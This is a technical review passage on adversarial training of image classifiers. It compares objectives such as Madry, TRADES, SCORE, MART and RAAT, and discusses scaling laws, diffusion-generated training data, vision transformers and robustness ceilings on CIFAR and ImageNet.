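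For ℓ∞ attacks, much of the shortfall remains even with the extra images. Normal training also improves with them, so natural accuracy should be compared with a baseline of 96.4%. Measured this way, the accuracy drop falls from 7.9 to 4.6 points for Madry training and from 11.2 to 6.7 for TRADES, so using eleven times as many images reduces the drop by about two-fifths. The robustness gap falls from 41.5 to 33.3 points for Madry training, but only from 28.6 to 26.6 for TRADES, because its natural accuracy rose almost as much as its robust accuracy.

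## Do the objectives ask for more than robustness needs?

Extra images removed only part of the accuracy drop, so the objectives themselves may be part of the cause. A robust classifier has to give the same label to every allowed version of an image, but both objectives can penalize a network even when the label stays the same. The Madry loss reaches zero only if the network gives the original label a probability of 1 at the worst perturbation, and the TRADES penalty reaches zero only if the class probabilities don't change. Suppose a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 on an unchanged image and 0.60 on the attacked version. The attack has failed, but Madry training still pushes the network to raise the 0.60, and TRADES pushes it to bring the two probabilities closer together. If the attacked version is a less typical member of its class, the lower probability may be accurate.

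### When the true class probability varies

Suppose the input is a single number *x*, and inputs with this value belong to the positive class 80% of the time. That share is 60% at the lowest value the perturbation budget allows and 95% at the highest. The positive class is more likely throughout that range, so a model that reports the true probabilities gives every input in it the same label and is robust at *x*.

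Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, point out that the Madry objective nevertheless penalises this model. They write *p*(*x*) for the true class probabilities at *x* and *p*_θ(*x*) for the model's, and compare two errors:

$$R_{\text{Madry}} = \mathbb{E}_x \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x')\big) \qquad\quad R_{\text{SCORE}} = \mathbb{E}_x \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x')\,\|\,p_\theta(x')\big)$$

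The Madry error compares the model's output at *x*′ with the truth at *x*. Their replacement, SCORE (self-consistent robust error), compares it with the truth at *x*′. For the input above, the errors are:

| Model's probabilities at the lower end, at *x* and at the upper end | Madry error | SCORE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.80, 0.95 (the truth) | 0.140 | 0 |
| 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | 0 | 0.105 |

The Madry error is lower for the model that ignores the input than for the true model. It even penalizes the true model most at the upper end, where the positive class is more certain. Pang and colleagues call the bias toward constant outputs local invariance and want to replace it with local equivariance, meaning that the output follows the true probabilities as the input changes. They trained a small network on 60,000 samples of a similar one-dimensional problem. It did not converge to the true probabilities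 with the Madry error, but it nearly did with SCORE.

Pang and colleagues believe this mismatch is one of the essential reasons for the trade-off, but it explains wrong probabilities better than wrong labels. Suppose the likelier label never changes within a budget, and the budgets of inputs with different likelier labels don't overlap. Then raising the likelier label's probability to one half, at any *x*′ where a model gives it less, cannot increase the Madry error. So with enough capacity and data, some model that minimises the Madry error makes the same decisions as the Bayes classifier, however flat its probabilities are. Under these assumptions, the excessive demand can lower natural accuracy only indirectly, by using up the network's capacity or by making a limited training set harder to learn from. Pang and colleagues also assume that the likelier label never changes within a budget,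 so they test their networks with ordinary robust accuracy. They expect some trade-off to remain when data are limited.

### Squared error in place of KL divergence

Nobody knows the true class probabilities of photographs, and an attack on SCORE would also need their gradient. Pang and colleagues tried to estimate this gradient with generative models, but the estimates varied too much to be useful. They turned to a bound instead. If a true distance *D* replaces KL in both errors, then

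$$\big|R^D_{\text{Madry}} - C\big| \;\le\; R^D_{\text{SCORE}} \;\le\; R^D_{\text{Madry}} + C, \qquad C = \mathbb{E}_x \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} D\big(p(x),\, p(x')\big)$$

The constant *C* measures how much the true probabilities vary within the budget. The upper bound follows from the triangle inequality, because the distance from *p*(*x*′) to *p*_θ(*x*′) is at most the distance from *p*(*x*′) to *p*(*x*) plus the distance from *p*(*x*) to *p*_θ(*x*′). In the example, if *D* is the difference between the positive-class probabilities, *C* is 0.2. The constant model has a Madry error of 0 and a SCORE of 0.2, while the true model has a Madry error of 0.2 and a SCORE of 0.

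Reducing the Madry error below *C* therefore moves the model away from the truth. In a toy problem with *C* ≈ 0.12, SCORE fell for about 100 training steps and began to rise once the Madry error reached that value. Pang and colleagues suggest that robust overfitting happens for the same reason, though they don't claim this is conclusive. The explanation doesn't fit well, because Rice and colleagues found that ordinary robust accuracy on test images got worse, whereas the ordinary robust error in the toy problem kept falling.

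KL divergence violates the triangle inequality, so it is not a distance. But training with plain distances worked badly. With the sum of absolute differences, natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 never exceeded 70.0%, compared with about 83% for KL. A similar bound holds for increasing convex functions of a distance, so Pang and colleagues settled on one such function, squared error, which is the sum of squared differences between two lists of probabilities. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them with AutoAttack at 8/255, averaging over five runs.

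| Objective | Loss | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madry | KL | 82.46% | 48.39% |
| Madry | Squared error | 82.13% | 49.41% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | KL | 81.47% | 49.14% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | Squared error | 83.50% | 49.44% |

Using squared error raises robust accuracy by one point in Madry training and natural accuracy by two points in TRADES, with little change in the other measure. In the original β sweep for TRADES, lowering β from 5 to 3 also raised natural accuracy by about two points, but it reduced robust accuracy by one point, so changing β alone probably wouldn't produce the same improvement. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the squared-error networks used half the learning rate and a different rule for choosing checkpoints.

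But these results don't confirm the diagnosis. Squared error changes how the loss measures a difference but keeps the old target, so the TRADES penalty is still zero only when the two outputs are identical. A simpler explanation is that squared error is bounded. With two classes, if the probability of the correct class falls from 0.1 to 0.01, cross-entropy rises from 2.3 to 4.6, but squared error rises only from 1.62 to 1.96. Images that the network gets badly wrong then have less influence on training, which could help whether or not true probabilities vary within the budget.

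### Perturbations that change the true class

Requiring a constant output does direct harm if the perturbation budget includes images of another class. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call such an image an invariance adversarial example if people give it a new label but the model keeps the old one. In an ordinary adversarial example, the model changes its label although people would keep the old one.

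They built these examples for MNIST. For each of 100 test digits, a program searched for the closest training image of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and used that image to alter the digit within the budget. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the altered digits, mixed with unaltered ones. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

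| Budget (ℓ∞, pixel values from 0 to 1) | Made by program | Made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

On the successful program-made examples at 0.3, a normally trained network matched the new human label 33% of the time, and Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network never did. There were only 21 such images, but the pattern held across a range of models. Networks trained with a larger ε matched the human labels less often, and those trained at 0.2 did worse than undefended ones on examples made at 0.3 or more.

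One network has been mathematically proven to have at least 87% accuracy on the MNIST test set under any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 program-made examples at that limit, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. On the handmade ones, it agreed with people on 12%. The proof is correct, but under the standard definition of robust accuracy, the network is right if it labels an altered 3 as a 3, even when people now read it as a 5.

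A network can learn this because MNIST digits are centred, straightened and nearly black and white. Some properties that remain stable under large changes, such as the number of bright pixels, predict the label in MNIST but don't define the digit. Tramèr and colleagues found that also rotating and shifting digits during training brought networks' predictions closer to human labels, although networks trained with large budgets still did worse than an undefended one.

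The result also suggests that the distance between classes in a dataset can't establish that a budget is safe. Yang and colleagues found that MNIST training images of different classes are at least 0.737 apart. People still changed their label for about a fifth of the digits altered by 0.3, because an altered digit needn't closely resemble any image in the dataset. For the same reason, the distance of 0.212 on CIFAR-10 can't prove that 8/255 is safe for every image.

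But there is no comparable evidence that the usual budget of 8/255 is too large. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255, more than three times that budget, reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10, and other work in which 32/255 was enough to blend one class into another. They expect the problem to appear on natural images once networks can withstand larger changes. At current budgets, the more plausible concern is that a few ambiguous images become harder to recognise, while most stay as clear as before.

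No single ε can suit every image, because some images have a close neighbour of another class and also a more distant version of the same class. A small ε allows a network to misclassify the distant version, while a large ε forces it to mislabel the neighbour. Changing the norm would not easily fix this, since Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance without this defect is as hard as solving the classification task.

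### Relaxing one term at a time

Several methods keep the overall form of adversarial training but relax its demands on some of the images. MART, or misclassification-aware adversarial training, changes the weight on the penalty. Its designers trained a network with PGD until it classified 87% of the training images correctly. They then compared the 13% it got wrong with an equally large sample of those it got right. As *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports, leaving the misclassified images unperturbed during training lowered robustness drastically, while leaving the other sample unperturbed hardly affected it. The MART loss is

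$$\mathrm{BCE}\big(f_\theta(x'),\,y\big) \;+\; \lambda\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x')\big)$$

where *p*_y(*x*) is the network's probability for the correct class on the unchanged image. BCE, boosted cross-entropy, is the ordinary cross-entropy at *x*′ plus −ln(1 − *q*), with *q* the highest probability of any wrong class there. *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) gives the usual weight as λ = 6.

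In the earlier example, an attack lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.9 to 0.6 on one image and from 0.3 to 0.2 on another. At a weight of 6, the TRADES penalties are 1.36 and 0.17. MART multiplies the penalties by 1 − *p*_y(*x*), which reduces them to 0.14 and 0.12. It therefore largely removes the penalty for changes in probability on images that the network already classifies correctly. On misclassified images, the TRADES penalty tends to preserve the wrong prediction, whereas the first term of MART trains the network to give the attacked version the correct label.

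Max-margin adversarial training (MMA) changes the size of the perturbation. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, argue that a fixed ε is arbitrary and that images differ in how much change they can tolerate. They define an image's margin *d*(*x*) as the length of the shortest perturbation δ\* that makes the network misclassify it, and minimise

$$\sum_{\substack{x \text{ classified correctly}\\ d(x)\,<\,d_{\max}}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta^*,\, y) \;+\; \sum_{x \text{ misclassified}} L(\theta,\, x,\, y)$$

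Each perturbed image lies exactly on the current decision boundary, so an ambiguous image gets a small perturbation and a clear image gets a larger one. Lowering the loss at the perturbed image moves the boundary away from the original image until the margin reaches *d*_max, when the image drops out of the sum. To approximate δ\*, the program runs PGD once and then searches along the direction PGD found for the point where the prediction changes.

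MMA doesn't perturb misclassified images. *A3T* (2022) describes this as an implicit treatment of them, since an image that is already misclassified has the lowest possible margin. *MART* found that leaving misclassified images unperturbed greatly reduces robustness.

Friendly adversarial training changes the strength of the attack. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, noticed that PGD often moves an image far past the decision boundary, among images of another class. In a small network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes, the internal responses to attacked images of the two classes became thoroughly mixed, making them hard to separate. They therefore use the perturbation with the lowest loss among those that the network misclassifies with some confidence. In practice, PGD stops a set number of steps after the first misclassification.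 If that number equals the full number of steps, the method is ordinary Madry training. Images that resist the attack still receive the full ten steps.

Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, found that adversarial training pushes the decision boundary further than necessary in some of the directions that attacks use. Helper-based adversarial training (HAT) limits this movement by also training on deliberately mislabelled "helper" examples. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) reports the same excess and attributes the trade-off partly to it. Hameed and Buesser (2022), in *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting*, added helper examples to several remedies for robust overfitting and reported higher natural accuracy with no loss of robust accuracy.

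### Weaker attacks near the boundary

These methods treat images close to the decision boundary differently. MMA and HAT relax the demands on them, while GAIRAT and MAIL give them more weight, on the grounds that an attacker can change their predicted class most easily. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, April 2026) tested how much these images contribute to robustness.

They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with the Madry objective at 8/255, leaving misclassified images unperturbed as in MMA. They called a correctly classified image a boundary image if an attack with a tenth of the budget, 0.8/255, could make the model misclassify it. In separate runs, they reduced the perturbation to 0.8/255 or to zero, either for the boundary images or for all the other correctly classified images.

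Weakening the perturbation on boundary images barely changed robust accuracy, and a suitable small perturbation raised natural accuracy. Weakening it on the other images severely reduced robustness. Wang and colleagues conclude that training on fully perturbed boundary images needlessly complicates the decision boundary and does little to help the network classify new images.

That conclusion is limited because this experiment, unlike the MART one, didn't compare equally large groups, and weakening the attack on a small group would matter less whatever the group contained. Also, a perturbation of 0.8/255 is by definition still enough to make the network misclassify every boundary image, so that run resembles friendly adversarial training, which also uses a perturbation just strong enough to cause an error. The run with no perturbation is better evidence that these images matter little.

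Wang and colleagues built a method on this result, robust alignment adversarial training (RAAT). It uses the full budget for most images and a tenth of it for boundary images. It also adds a consistency term:

1. The program makes two randomly cropped or flipped copies of an image and attacks each.
2. It blends the two attacked copies into one image.
3. It penalises the difference between the network's output for this blend and the same blend of its outputs for the two unattacked copies.

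The stated aim, which resembles that of Pang and colleagues, is for the network's internal response to change in step with the input as long as the label stays the same. But if the two copies and their attacked versions were identical, the consistency term would require the same output before and after the attack, as TRADES does. The consistency term therefore partly restores the requirement that the method's other term relaxes for boundary images.

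The table compares RAAT with the two standard objectives under AutoAttack at 8/255. Each cell gives natural accuracy, then robust accuracy, averaged over three runs. The wide network is 28 layers deep and ten times the standard width. Tiny-ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet.

| Dataset and network | Madry | TRADES | RAAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.92 / 46.74 | 79.67 / 47.62 | 83.69 / 47.94 |
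| CIFAR-10, wide | 87.49 / 50.96 | 85.35 / 51.88 | 87.54 / 51.76 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 56.56 / 25.02 | 55.39 / 24.51 | 58.53 / 25.65 |
| CIFAR-100, wide | 59.95 / 27.27 | 59.51 / 27.71 | 59.89 / 27.81 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, wide | 47.79 / 20.00 | 51.14 / 20.02 | 49.32 / 21.30 |

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, RAAT is 4.0 points more accurate than TRADES on unchanged images and about equally robust. The advantage shrinks on the wide network, and TRADES has higher natural accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet. Much of the gain may come from the augmented copies. The earlier method in *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, which requires only that attacked versions of two augmented copies get similar outputs, reached 83.42% natural and 47.72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, almost the same as RAAT. Wang and colleagues report that each of RAAT's two parts helps on its own.

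The TRADES baseline is also weak. Using the same architecture and nearly the same recipe, Pang and colleagues got 81.47% natural and 49.14% robust accuracy from TRADES with KL, which is 1.8 and 1.5 points higher than the baseline. Their squared-error version matches RAAT's natural accuracy to within 0.2 points and is 1.5 points more robust. RAAT's designers ran all the RAAT tests themselves, on small images and on networks no larger than the wide one in the table, so the tests don't show whether the method would help the much larger networks at the top of RobustBench.

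### Moving the curve or moving along it

Some of these methods may only move to another point on the same trade-off curve. Wang and colleagues collected AutoAttack results for most of the methods above on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18. They trained the Madry, TRADES, MART and RAAT networks themselves and took the other figures from earlier papers, so differences of about a percentage point between the two groups mean little.

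| Method | What it changes | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madry | | 56.56% | 25.02% |
| TRADES | | 55.39% | 24.51% |
| MART | Weight on the penalty | 49.83% | 25.00% |
| MMA | Size of each perturbation | 60.60% | 18.40% |
| HAT | Excess margin | 59.19% | 23.75% |
| GAIRAT | More weight near the boundary | 58.43% | 17.54% |
| MAIL | More weight near the boundary | 60.74% | 22.44% |
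| RAAT | Weaker attack near the boundary, plus consistency | 58.53% | 25.65% |

MART loses 6.7 points of natural accuracy relative to Madry training and gains no robust accuracy. Its 1.3-point lead under 10-step PGD disappears under AutoAttack. The same happens on CIFAR-10, where MART with ResNet-18 scores 53.61% under PGD, compared with 51.81% for Madry training, but 46.70% under AutoAttack, compared with 46.74%.

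MMA gains 4.0 points of natural accuracy but loses 6.6 points of robust accuracy. Testing at one budget is somewhat unfair to MMA, which is designed for a large average margin, and Ding and colleagues report higher robust accuracy averaged over several budgets. But for someone who needs resistance at 8/255, MMA is only a different point on the trade-off curve, and not a good one, since MAIL scores higher on both measures.

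Giving boundary images more weight has the worst AutoAttack results. In a second comparison, on CIFAR-10 with a variant of ResNet-18, GAIRAT reaches 78.7% natural and 37.7% robust accuracy, and MAIL reaches 79.5% and 39.6%. Both methods do worse on both measures than Madry training with averaged model weights, which reaches 83.5% and 49.9%, and their robust accuracy is more than ten points lower. This agrees with the boundary experiment, because more weight on boundary images means relatively less on the images that contribute most to robustness. MAIL's designers had already found GAIRAT's measure of closeness to the boundary unreliable, but their own measure didn't solve the problem.

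Friendly adversarial training seems to move along the trade-off curve. In the *Bag of Tricks* experiments, the early-stopped attack raised accuracy on unchanged images but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by almost as much. In Pang and colleagues' comparison, a 34-layer wide network from Zhang and colleagues has 84.52% natural and 53.51% robust accuracy, both slightly below those of the better-tuned TRADES network from the *Bag of Tricks* experiments. HAT is harder to place because it gains 2.6 points of natural accuracy over Madry training but loses 1.3 points of robust accuracy, and Madry training with a slightly smaller ε might produce the same change.

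Squared error and RAAT have the strongest evidence of improving the trade-off curve, because each beats a baseline on one measure without a clear loss on the other. RAAT's most convincing result is on CIFAR-10, where adding it to ReBAT, an existing method that rebalances the relative strength of the attack and the network, raised natural accuracy from 82.09% to 82.76% and robust accuracy from 50.72% to 51.65%. However, Wang and colleagues rank methods by the mean of the two accuracies, which can rise without any improvement in the curve. In the original TRADES sweep, changing β from 1 to 3 raised the mean by 0.9 points, more than RAAT's 0.5-point lead over the next-best method on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18.

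Pang and colleagues varied β with squared error, on a 28-layer wide network trained with a million additional generated images. Lowering β from 6 to 3 raised natural accuracy from 86.64% to 88.60% and left robust accuracy at about 61%. A published network with the same architecture and generated images, but trained with KL, had 85.97% natural accuracy and 60.73% robust accuracy. Most of the 2.6-point difference in natural accuracy between the KL network and the squared-error network with β = 3 therefore comes from the lower β. Only testing the same β values with KL could show how much of the gain from lowering β depended on squared error.

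## How far have more data and larger models narrowed the gap?

Changes to the objective have moved results on CIFAR-10 by a point or two, while generated training images and larger networks have moved them much further. The 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues has 87.14% natural accuracy and 44.04% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that reached 93.68% and 73.71%, and RobustBench still ranked it first in April 2026. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 95.76% and 74.97%, but RobustBench did not list its network in April 2026, so those figures come from the paper's own AutoAttack runs.

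On CIFAR-100, the top network on RobustBench comes from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023), and Wu and colleagues again report higher figures. All scores in the table are for attacks of size 8/255.

| Dataset | Network | Extra training images | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-94-16 (Bartoldson) | 300 million generated | 93.68% | 73.71% | 2024 |
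| CIFAR-10 | ViT-L/2 (Wu) | 50 million generated | 95.76% | 74.97% | 2025 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-70-16 (Wang, Pang) | 50 million generated | 75.22% | 42.66% | 2023 |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT-L/2 (Wu) | 50 million generated | 82.45% | 44.07% | 2025 |

WideResNet-94-16 is a residual network with 94 layers and 16 times the standard width. ViT-L/2 is a large vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches (here 2 by 2 pixels) and processes each patch using information from all the others.

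MeanSparse would be first on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list if RobustBench ranked networks by AutoAttack alone. It adds an operation to Bartoldson and colleagues' trained network, and scores 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack adapted to that operation. Croce and colleagues invite such adapted attacks to keep designers from tuning their defences to AutoAttack.

On ImageNet, with the usual budget of 4/255, *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) cites a Swin-B transformer with 75.05% natural and 47.42% robust accuracy, and its own largest network reached 47.60% robust accuracy. Adversarial training lowered natural accuracy by about 10 points for the paper's own transformers, the largest of which reached 82.65% with normal training. With the same budget, *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) got 74.36% natural and 38.61% robust accuracy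 from Swin-B after only ten epochs of adversarial training. Today's best results are probably higher, because by February 2025 the top 24 ImageNet networks on RobustBench included the larger Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L.

### Training on generated images

The extra training images in the table come from diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into an image by removing the noise in small steps.

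1. Researchers train a diffusion model on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images.
2. The model produces millions of new images. The label of each is either the class that the model was told to draw or, as in robust self-training, the class that a normally trained classifier assigns.
3. Each training batch mixes generated and real images. Bartoldson and colleagues used seven generated images for every real one.
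4. The training program attacks every image in the batch and applies the Madry or TRADES loss unchanged.

The generator was trained on the same 50,000 photographs, so its images contain no new observations. They probably help because a good generator produces plausible approximations of other photographs of deer or trucks, and because the network no longer trains on the same few images hundreds of times, which is when robust overfitting sets in.

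Wu and colleagues varied the share of generated images while training a smaller transformer, ViT-B/2, for 1,000 epochs. With real images alone, it reached 77.16% natural accuracy and 56.85% under 40-step PGD. With 90% generated images, it reached 94.40% and 73.77%, and with generated images alone, 94.41% and 73.56%. The 17-point gains overstate the benefit of generated images because the real-image baseline is poor: training for 1,000 epochs on 50,000 images without early stopping makes overfitting likely. Still, a network can do about as well without real images, provided that the generator has learned from them. Bartoldson and colleagues found the same with a wide residual network, which reached 93.27% natural and 71.7% robust accuracy on generated images only.

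RobustBench's figures for WideResNet-70-16 show the progress on a fixed architecture. The 2020 results come from Gowal and colleagues' *Uncovering the Limits*. The 2021 results come from *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (one million images) and *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (100 million), and the 2023 result from Wang, Pang and colleagues.

| Year | Extra images | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
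|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 2020 | Real photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 1 million generated | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 2021 | 100 million generated | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | 50 million generated | 93.25% | 70.69% |

In 2021, robust accuracy was only 1.9 points higher with a hundred times as many generated images, and natural accuracy was still lower than with real photographs. Wang, Pang and colleagues used half as many images, generated by a better diffusion model, and gained about 4.5 points in both natural and robust accuracy. The training recipes also differ, so the table can't isolate the effect of image quality.

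### A formula for robust accuracy

Bartoldson and colleagues measured the effects of network size, number of images and image quality separately. They trained wide residual networks of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million weights, on 5 to 100 million images. The images came from seven versions of diffusion-type generators. They measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of an image-recognition network's responses to real and generated images. The generators' FIDs ranged from 35.54 to 1.65, where 0 means identical statistics. Every run used TRADES with β = 5, and nearly every image appeared only once in a run.

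They then fitted a formula for the TRADES loss on attacked test images:

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16}$$

Here *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. The third stays, and worse images make it larger. The formula also predicted the losses for two generators that they had left out of the fit. A second fit, a straight line, converts the loss to accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, which tends to be about a point higher than accuracy under AutoAttack:

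$$\text{robust accuracy} \approx 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$$

The record network has 366 million weights and was trained on 500 million samples, some of them more than once. At an FID of 1.65, the three terms of the predicted loss are 0.059, 0.075 and 0.561. Their sum, 0.695, corresponds to 73.7% accuracy, which is close to the measured value. The third term, about four-fifths of the loss, cannot be removed by a larger network or more images of this quality. Perfect images (FID = 0) would raise the predicted accuracy to 78% for the same network and number of images.

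The computation is about 7,822 × *N* × *D* arithmetic operations, or 1.4 × 10²¹ for the record network. With the best split of computation between *N* and *D*, the first two terms together fall in proportion to the computation raised to the power −0.12 (the product of 0.24 and 0.23 divided by their sum). Halving them therefore takes more than 350 times the computation. With 10²⁵ operations, about 7,000 times as many as the record network used, and images with an FID of 1.76, Bartoldson and colleagues predict a loss of 0.61, which corresponds to about 80% accuracy, only six points above the record.

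The formula was more useful for correcting wasteful training. By this formula, Wang, Pang and colleagues had used too large a network for their number of images. With the same amount of computation, a network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million reached 71.59% robust accuracy, 0.9 percentage points higher than theirs, and nearly the same natural accuracy.

### The ceiling and the human test

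With unlimited weights and unlimited perfect images, only the constant 0.48 remains, and the predicted robust accuracy is 90%. With unlimited images of the best quality available to Bartoldson and colleagues, the predicted accuracy is 84%. They estimate that even with perfect images, reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest AI chips of 2024.

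The ceiling is less certain than the predictions for networks of realistic size. The straight line reaches 100% accuracy at a loss of 0.34, so a ceiling below 100% depends on the difference between 0.34 and 0.48. Both values are far below the record network's loss, and a modest error in either fit would move the ceiling by several points. A second formula by Bartoldson and colleagues gives a constant of 0.52, which lowers the ceiling to 87%. Both formulas describe only one family of networks trained with one objective.

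To check whether a ceiling below 100% made sense, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images that their record-setting network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked images, and the three people then labelled the originals. On average, the people labelled 64% of the attacked images correctly. Assuming they would also label the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%.

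Some attacked images had become hard to recognise, and others looked like a clear example of another class. AutoAttack altered one image of a horse so that people disagreed with its label. Bartoldson and colleagues called an image valid if at least two of the four labellers, or one with high confidence, gave the original label. By this rule, 727 images (7.3% of the test set) were invalid. The network and most of the labellers made the same mistake on 39% of these.

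Tramèr and colleagues expected that as networks became more robust, attacks on natural images would start to change the class people see. The human test is evidence that this has begun with perturbations of 8/255. It also weakens the argument that human vision proves a near-zero robustness gap is possible, at least for 32×32-pixel images.

The 90.46% figure is rough, though. Accuracy on the attacked images was about 25% lower than on their originals, so people also mislabelled more than a tenth of the originals, and the attack does not explain all of the missing 9.5 points. The three people knew the project but had no special training for the task. The attack was also designed to fool the network, so one designed to fool people might succeed more often. The close match between 90.46% and the predicted ceiling of 90% could easily be a coincidence, given how uncertain both numbers are.

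A score of 100% is the wrong target for this benchmark, because a network would have to call an image a horse even after most people had begun to see a dog. Measured against people's score of 90%, the best networks fall about 16 points short instead of 26. With the invalid images removed, the gap is about 17 points, as the record network scores 79.49% and people score 96.46%.

Invalid images may also affect training. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that looks partly like a dog after the ten-step attack used in training, and TRADES would still push the network to give it the same output as the original. Resistance to small changes also does not make a network categorize images as people do, according to a study of 21 robust ImageNet networks, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026).

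### Vision transformers

Wide residual networks held the CIFAR-10 record for years, and earlier vision transformers had not matched them. Wu and colleagues suspected that transformers overfit small datasets, so they trained them with TRADES on the 50 million generated images from Wang, Pang and colleagues.

| Network | Epochs | β | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 (Wang, Pang) | 2,000 | 5 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
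| ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 5 | 93.39% | 70.98% |
| ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 3 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| ViT-B/2 | 6,000 | 3 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 | 2,000 | 3 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| ViT-L/2 | 10,000 | 3 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

With the same images, number of epochs and β, the transformer is only 0.1 points more accurate and 0.3 points more robust, though it has a third as many weights. The rest of the improvement comes from a lower β, longer training and a larger network. The architecture may matter more at scale. For a wide residual network the size of ViT-L/2, trained on as many samples of the same quality, Bartoldson and colleagues' formula predicts about 73% robust accuracy under PGD. ViT-L/2 scores two points higher than this under AutoAttack, which is a stronger attack.

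The effect of β is more informative about the trade-off than the record is. Wu and colleagues trained ViT-B/2 with five values:

| | β = 2 | β = 3 | β = 4 | β = 5 | β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural accuracy | 95.21% | 94.35% | 94.07% | 93.39% | 93.07% |
| Robust accuracy | 71.22% | 71.31% | 71.06% | 70.98% | 70.69% |

In the original sweep, Zhang and colleagues gained 2.4 points of robust accuracy and lost 3.5 points of natural accuracy by raising β from 2 to 5. With 50 million generated images, the same change lowers both. Over this range there is almost no trade-off, and the customary β = 6 is a bad choice. Wu and colleagues report one result per setting, so the small differences in robust accuracy may be noise, but natural accuracy falls steadily, by 2.1 points from β = 2 to β = 6. They didn't report results for β below 2, where robust accuracy must eventually fall as β decreases.

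### Fine-tuning pretrained networks

Starting from a network already trained on a larger dataset takes less compute. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) adapted transformers pretrained on ImageNet to CIFAR-10 by changing only 5% of the weights. Their method, SAFT, runs adversarial training for one epoch, adds up the size of each weight's gradient and selects the weights with the largest totals. It then continues adversarial training on those weights and leaves the rest at their pretrained values.

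The choice of which weights to train matters a great deal. When Wang and colleagues trained only the 5% of weights with the largest gradients on unattacked images, ViT-B reached 54.33% natural accuracy and 25.36% accuracy under 20-step PGD. With the weights selected by SAFT, it reached 82.55% and 44.41%. The table compares SAFT with full adversarial training of the same ViT-B under AutoAttack at 8/255.

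| Objective | Weights trained | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | | 96.26% | 0.00% |
| Madry | All | 85.04% | 41.16% |
| Madry | SAFT | 82.55% | 41.61% |
| TRADES | All | 86.24% | 41.38% |
| TRADES | SAFT | 87.00% | 41.04% |

SAFT matches full training in robust accuracy, but the accuracy drop under the Madry objective grows from 11.2 to 13.7 points. Wang and colleagues describe SAFT as improving the trade-off but acknowledge that the trade-off remains and that natural accuracy is lower than with full training in most settings. On CIFAR-100, SAFT reached 62.60% natural and 21.80% robust accuracy, below full training on both measures.

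Pretraining on ordinary photographs also appears to be a poor substitute for generated images in adversarial training. All four adversarially trained networks in the table are less robust than the 2017 Madry network, and 30 points less robust than the ViT-B/2 that Wu and colleagues trained on generated images. That ViT-B/2 used smaller patches and 50 times as many epochs, so the comparison is uneven, but the difference is very large. SAFT reduces peak memory to 5.6 GiB, from 6.6 GiB for full training. It is no faster, because the program still computes every gradient, and either method takes just under five hours on one consumer graphics card.

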